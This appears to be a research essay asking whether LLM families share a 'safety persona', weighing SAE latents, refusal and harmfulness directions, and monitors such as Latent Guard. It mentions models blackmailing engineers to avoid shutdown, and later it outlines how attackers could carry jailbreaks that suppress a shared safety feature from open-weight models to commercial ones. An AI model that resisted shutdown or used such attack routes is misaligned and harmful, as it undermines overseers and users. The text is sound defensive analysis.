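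Neither feature has much to do with vigilance. A cautious character would have no reason to treat a sandwich as dangerous, and refusing to discuss 1989 doesn't protect Qwen's users from harm. But a search for a safety persona in Qwen that looks for latents whose removal reduces refusals could easily select the censorship latent, especially if the test prompts include political questions. Also testing the candidates on prompts about physical dangers, fraud and medical advice would reveal the mistake, because removing the censorship latent should have little effect on those responses.

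## What agreement across families would show about a general safety persona

Suppose researchers found cautious features in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and every other family they tested, and that steering with these features made each model refuse more. Nobody has shown this yet. Even if somebody did, it would take several more steps to conclude that the models have a general safety persona, meaning one cautious character that they all share and that keeps them safe. The argument needs five premises:

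1. The features agree because the models share a cautious character, and not just because of overlapping training data or similar search methods.
2. The features represent this character, rather than harm detection or refusal.
3. The character shapes the models' ordinary answers.
4. Strengthening it makes a model safer, not only more likely to refuse.
5. All of this also holds for the largest commercial models.

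### Other reasons for models to agree

Developers train their models on much of the same web text, and the models make many of the same mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares errors about writing systems in four model families. The pattern of false positives was nearly the same in each, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs of families. The paper attributes this to web text, which it describes as the only thing the families share. But the families also share the transformer design and some form of chat training, so the attribution isn't certain.

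*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping web text as one explanation for similar forecasting errors. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations are limited evidence that the models forecast alike, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happened, models that independently picked random probabilities between 20% and 80% would have errors that correlate at about 0.89.

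Models trained on overlapping text could have acquired a common safety persona from it, or they could have learned only the same warnings and apologies.

Some of the later training data also comes from the same few models. Yang and colleagues trained all six of their VLMs on answers written by GPT-4o-mini, and Vetter and colleagues used advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all four of their models. In the Anthropic essay *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that text about earlier chatbots enters the web data for later ones and seems to influence their personas. Llama and Qwen could therefore both have picked up a cautious manner indirectly, from ChatGPT's published answers.

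The search itself can also produce agreement. Vetter and colleagues looked in every model for categories from earlier papers and chose about 30 latents per model for steering. Most of the 200 latents at each end of their rankings concerned conversation structure, prompt format, single words or similar features. An SAE's dictionary is so large that it can supply examples of almost any category. If only one latent in 5,000 could pass for a cautious one, a dictionary of 131,072 would still contain about 26. Running the same search for an arbitrary category, such as cooking, would show how easily it can produce apparent agreement across four models.

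Language models also write most of the labels, but there is some evidence that their judgments match those of people. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a reward model, which scores answers to help train another model, and asked GPT-4o to rate latents from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. On 500 random latents, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators over 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

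However, a correct rating can still be too broad. The top-ranked latent in the search received a 5. It responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, so it is relevant to safety, but it doesn't represent caution. If a labeller gives the same broad label to a Llama latent that detects harm and a Qwen latent for a careful tone, the two models will seem to match.

Any model that refuses to explain bomb-making but answers questions about baking must distinguish between the two. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction in all three Llama and Qwen models they studied. We should expect something similar in every model with safety training, whether or not it has a cautious persona.

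### How far agreement should change the odds

Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false. Let "persona" be the hypothesis that the models share a cautious character, and "data alone" the hypothesis that overlapping data gave them the same warnings and refusals but no common character. Suppose the probability of finding cautious features in every family is 0.9 given persona and 0.8 given data alone. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) If we start with even odds, then

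new odds = (1/1) × (0.9/0.8) = 9/8

The probability of a shared persona has risen only from 50% to 9/17, or 53%.

We can count each family as separate evidence only if, under either hypothesis, the result for one family does not help us predict the result for the next. In that case, multiplying by 9/8 once for each of five families would give odds of 1.8 to 1, or 64%. But if all five learned from the same web pages, we could have predicted most of the later results from the first one.

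A test is much more informative if it would usually fail under the data-alone explanation. Suppose the probability that strengthening the feature also makes a model's choices on harmless tasks more careful is 0.7 under the persona explanation and 0.1 under the data-alone explanation. Observing this effect would raise the odds of the persona explanation from 9/8 to 63/8, a probability of 89%. If the choices didn't change, the odds would fall to 9/8 × 0.3/0.9 = 3/8, or 27%. Either result would change the odds more than finding the same feature in a sixth family.

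### A cautious character or a refusal switch

The main alternative to a persona is a refusal switch, a mechanism that detects harmful requests and declines them without affecting anything else. Zhao and colleagues provide evidence that its two parts can come apart within one model. They compared the activation h at the last token of an instruction with the average for harmful instructions, μ₁, and the average for harmless ones, μ₀:

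score = mean over layers of [cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)]

A positive score means the activation is closer to those of harmful instructions than to those of harmless ones. In Llama 2, harmless instructions that the model wrongly refused still scored as harmless, and many harmful instructions that it answered still scored as harmful. These mismatches fit separate mechanisms for recognising harm and refusing better than they fit a single safety persona, although a persona could also recognise a danger and be persuaded to help.

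The harmfulness directions also differed between categories of risk, while the refusal directions were more alike. So these models may not have a single representation of harm that covers drugs, fraud and weapons, though their representation of refusal seems more general.

They also found that removing the formatting tokens after the user's instruction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This result is harder to interpret because those tokens also mark the start of the Assistant's turn. The drop could mean that refusal depends on a trivial detail of the format, but it could equally mean that removing the tokens weakened a cautious Assistant character.

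Most of the persona studies searched the middle layers, where it may be hardest to tell whether a latent represents harm, refusal or both. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are tightly coupled in the middle layers and most distinct in the late ones.

The language of the prompt is another test, because a careful adviser should be as careful in Hindi as in English. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used prompts in eight languages to look for latents that predict harmful or harmless answers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In all three models, these latents were most informative in the late layers. They then removed the five latents that best predicted harmful answers to Hindi prompts. The cosine column shows how closely the decoder directions of the removed latents match those of latents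 that identify Hindi.

| Model | Cosine with Hindi latents | Answers still in Hindi | Highly fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.518 | Far fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.541 | Far fewer | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.041 | Nearly as many | 95.4% |

The intervention made harmful answers less common in all three models, so measuring only harm would have suggested agreement across them. But in Llama and Qwen, it also removed part of what keeps the model writing in Hindi. A monitor that used these latents might therefore partly track the language of the conversation.

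The difference may come from the SAEs rather than the models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen but used Google's for Gemma. Their intervention also replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so an SAE that represents Hindi poorly could damage the answers even if the five latents had nothing to do with Hindi. The intervention doesn't always cause such damage. When they swapped Vietnamese safety latents for Chinese ones at layer 19, Llama kept writing in Vietnamese almost perfectly, while Qwen's share of Vietnamese lines fell by 61 percentage points.

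In all three models, the late-layer safety latents for English had the least in common with those for other languages. Most persona experiments use English prompts, so a cautious feature that recurs across families in English may not recur across languages, even within one family.

### What a persona would predict

Marks and colleagues make the best case for taking personas seriously. Their account resembles Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment but covers chat training in general. In their account, a model learns characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

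This explains some otherwise strange results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also started to claim that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might. Training on insecure code makes a model broadly malicious, but not if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it on request is no sign of malice. We would not expect a mechanism that controlled only bird names or code to produce these side effects.

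If a model has a safety persona, its traits should change together on harmless prompts. Training it to refuse dangerous requests should also make it leave more time between trains when it plans a trip, or query an unclear clause when it edits a contract. Neither change would be expected if the training affected only whether the model refuses. The changes should appear in the model's choices as well as its wording, because training on refusals could make it say "please be careful" more often without making it more careful.

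The insecure-code result also suggests a control. Researchers could train one copy of a model on refusals, and another on the same refusals with prompts that ask it to decline everything. If the persona account is right, only the first copy should become more careful when planning trips.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the models. SAEs trained before chat training usually still work afterwards, and the same features are active when the Assistant shows a trait as when a fictional character does. They warn, though, that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that form later, which would bias the evidence towards their account. This is a particular problem for refusal, since an SAE trained on pretraining text may miss a refusal switch and show only the persona-like features.

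They leave open how much of a model's behaviour comes from the persona. One possibility they describe is that the model simulates the Assistant but also passes all its text through something like a content filter. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, outside any chat, it always changed the subject. The Assistant wasn't speaking, so a filter seems the simpler explanation.

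Another of their experiments supports the opposite view. They wrote a message in which a user promises a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, stopped just before the result, and had the model continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model was usually close to even across many versions of the prompt. The Assistant's preferences seem to affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The same influence could explain the change of subject, but Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter.

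### From a feature to a safe model

A feature can be present in a model without determining its behavior. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests too, but their internal harmfulness scores for these requests hardly changed. A safety persona could likewise remain in a model's activations after it has stopped influencing the answers.

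Steering doesn't fully solve this problem, because it can push a feature far beyond its normal range. To show that a cautious feature controls ordinary behaviour, researchers would have to vary it only within the range seen in everyday conversations and check whether the answers still become more or less careful.

Refusal is also only one part of safety. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. This can happen without a harmful request, so a stronger tendency to refuse might not prevent it. Vigilance could even make it worse if the model saw its own shutdown as a threat.

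Very little evidence shows whether findings from small open-weight models hold for the largest commercial ones. The work on GPT-4o found a toxic persona and a helpful assistant persona, but no clear safety persona. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their architectures and providers differ. This suggests frontier models could agree with one another more than small models do, but any of the reasons above might explain that agreement.

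The persona account may also become less accurate as developers do more training after pretraining. Marks and colleagues expect this training could give models goals that don't come from any persona. They didn't notice the account becoming less useful in 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they didn't measure its usefulness.

### The case for stronger evidence

In their ICML 2026 position paper, Gupta and colleagues argue that research describing AI failures in human terms often claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. The last column applies their scheme to the safety persona.

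| Evidence | What it must show | Safety persona so far |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model behaves this way in a defined setting | Attack success fell in six VLMs |
| Functional | The behaviour has a consistent effect on safety in realistic use | No test in realistic use |
| Causal-mechanistic | An intervention identifies the cause and excludes other explanations | Steering with latent #12 in one model, without excluding a harm detector |

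Gupta et al. cite Arditi et al.'s refusal direction as a good example of causal evidence, partly because ablating it left general abilities almost unchanged. By this standard, refusal directions have much better support than a safety persona does.

They also tested two published deception probes on honest text that had some of the surface features of lying. The probes often flagged harmless sarcasm, as well as text that the model had merely recited or translated. A caution feature needs the same kind of test. If it is as active when a model translates a bleach label as when the model gives careful advice, it probably represents the language of warnings rather than caution itself.

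One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was clear. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but they object to presenting uncertain findings as settled.

If Yang and colleagues' method of training on threatening pictures reduces successful attacks with few drawbacks, a developer seems to have a reason to use it, whatever explains the effect. The explanation matters once the developer relies on a cautious character to handle untested situations.

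### One monitor or one weakness

A shared safety feature could let one monitor work for many models, but this may save little work for simple harm detection. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a monitor that flags an instruction if its harmfulness score is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples for each model, so a developer can easily build a new one instead of transferring an old one. Transfer would help more with a persona, because there is no agreed set of examples for building a persona monitor.

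The same recipe also worked unevenly across families. Some jailbreaks put a harmful request into a prepared template. Of those that had already fooled the model, Latent Guard caught all in both Llama models but only 53.5% in Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, caught 91.4% in Qwen2. For jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard caught 75% in Qwen2 and Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Even if two families share a safety feature, a developer would still have to test the monitor on each type of attack in each model.

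A shared feature could also be a common weakness. An attacker could study it in an open-weight model, look for prompts that suppress it, and try them on commercial models whose weights are not public. If two models each fail on 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks defeat both. If both models rely on the same feature and it fails on the same prompts, as many as 10% of attacks could defeat both.

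Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that small models with the same safety training tend to fail on the same jailbreaks even if their pretraining data differs. The failures match far more closely between copies of one pretraining run.

Refusal features that exist in only one of two models, like those Jiralerspong and Bricken found, may have an advantage, because an attack that suppresses one of them might not work on the other model. A developer who relied on a shared feature would also want a safeguard that doesn't depend on that feature, such as a separate model that judges only the text of the conversation. That model would ideally come from a different family and have different safety training, or the same attack might work on it too.
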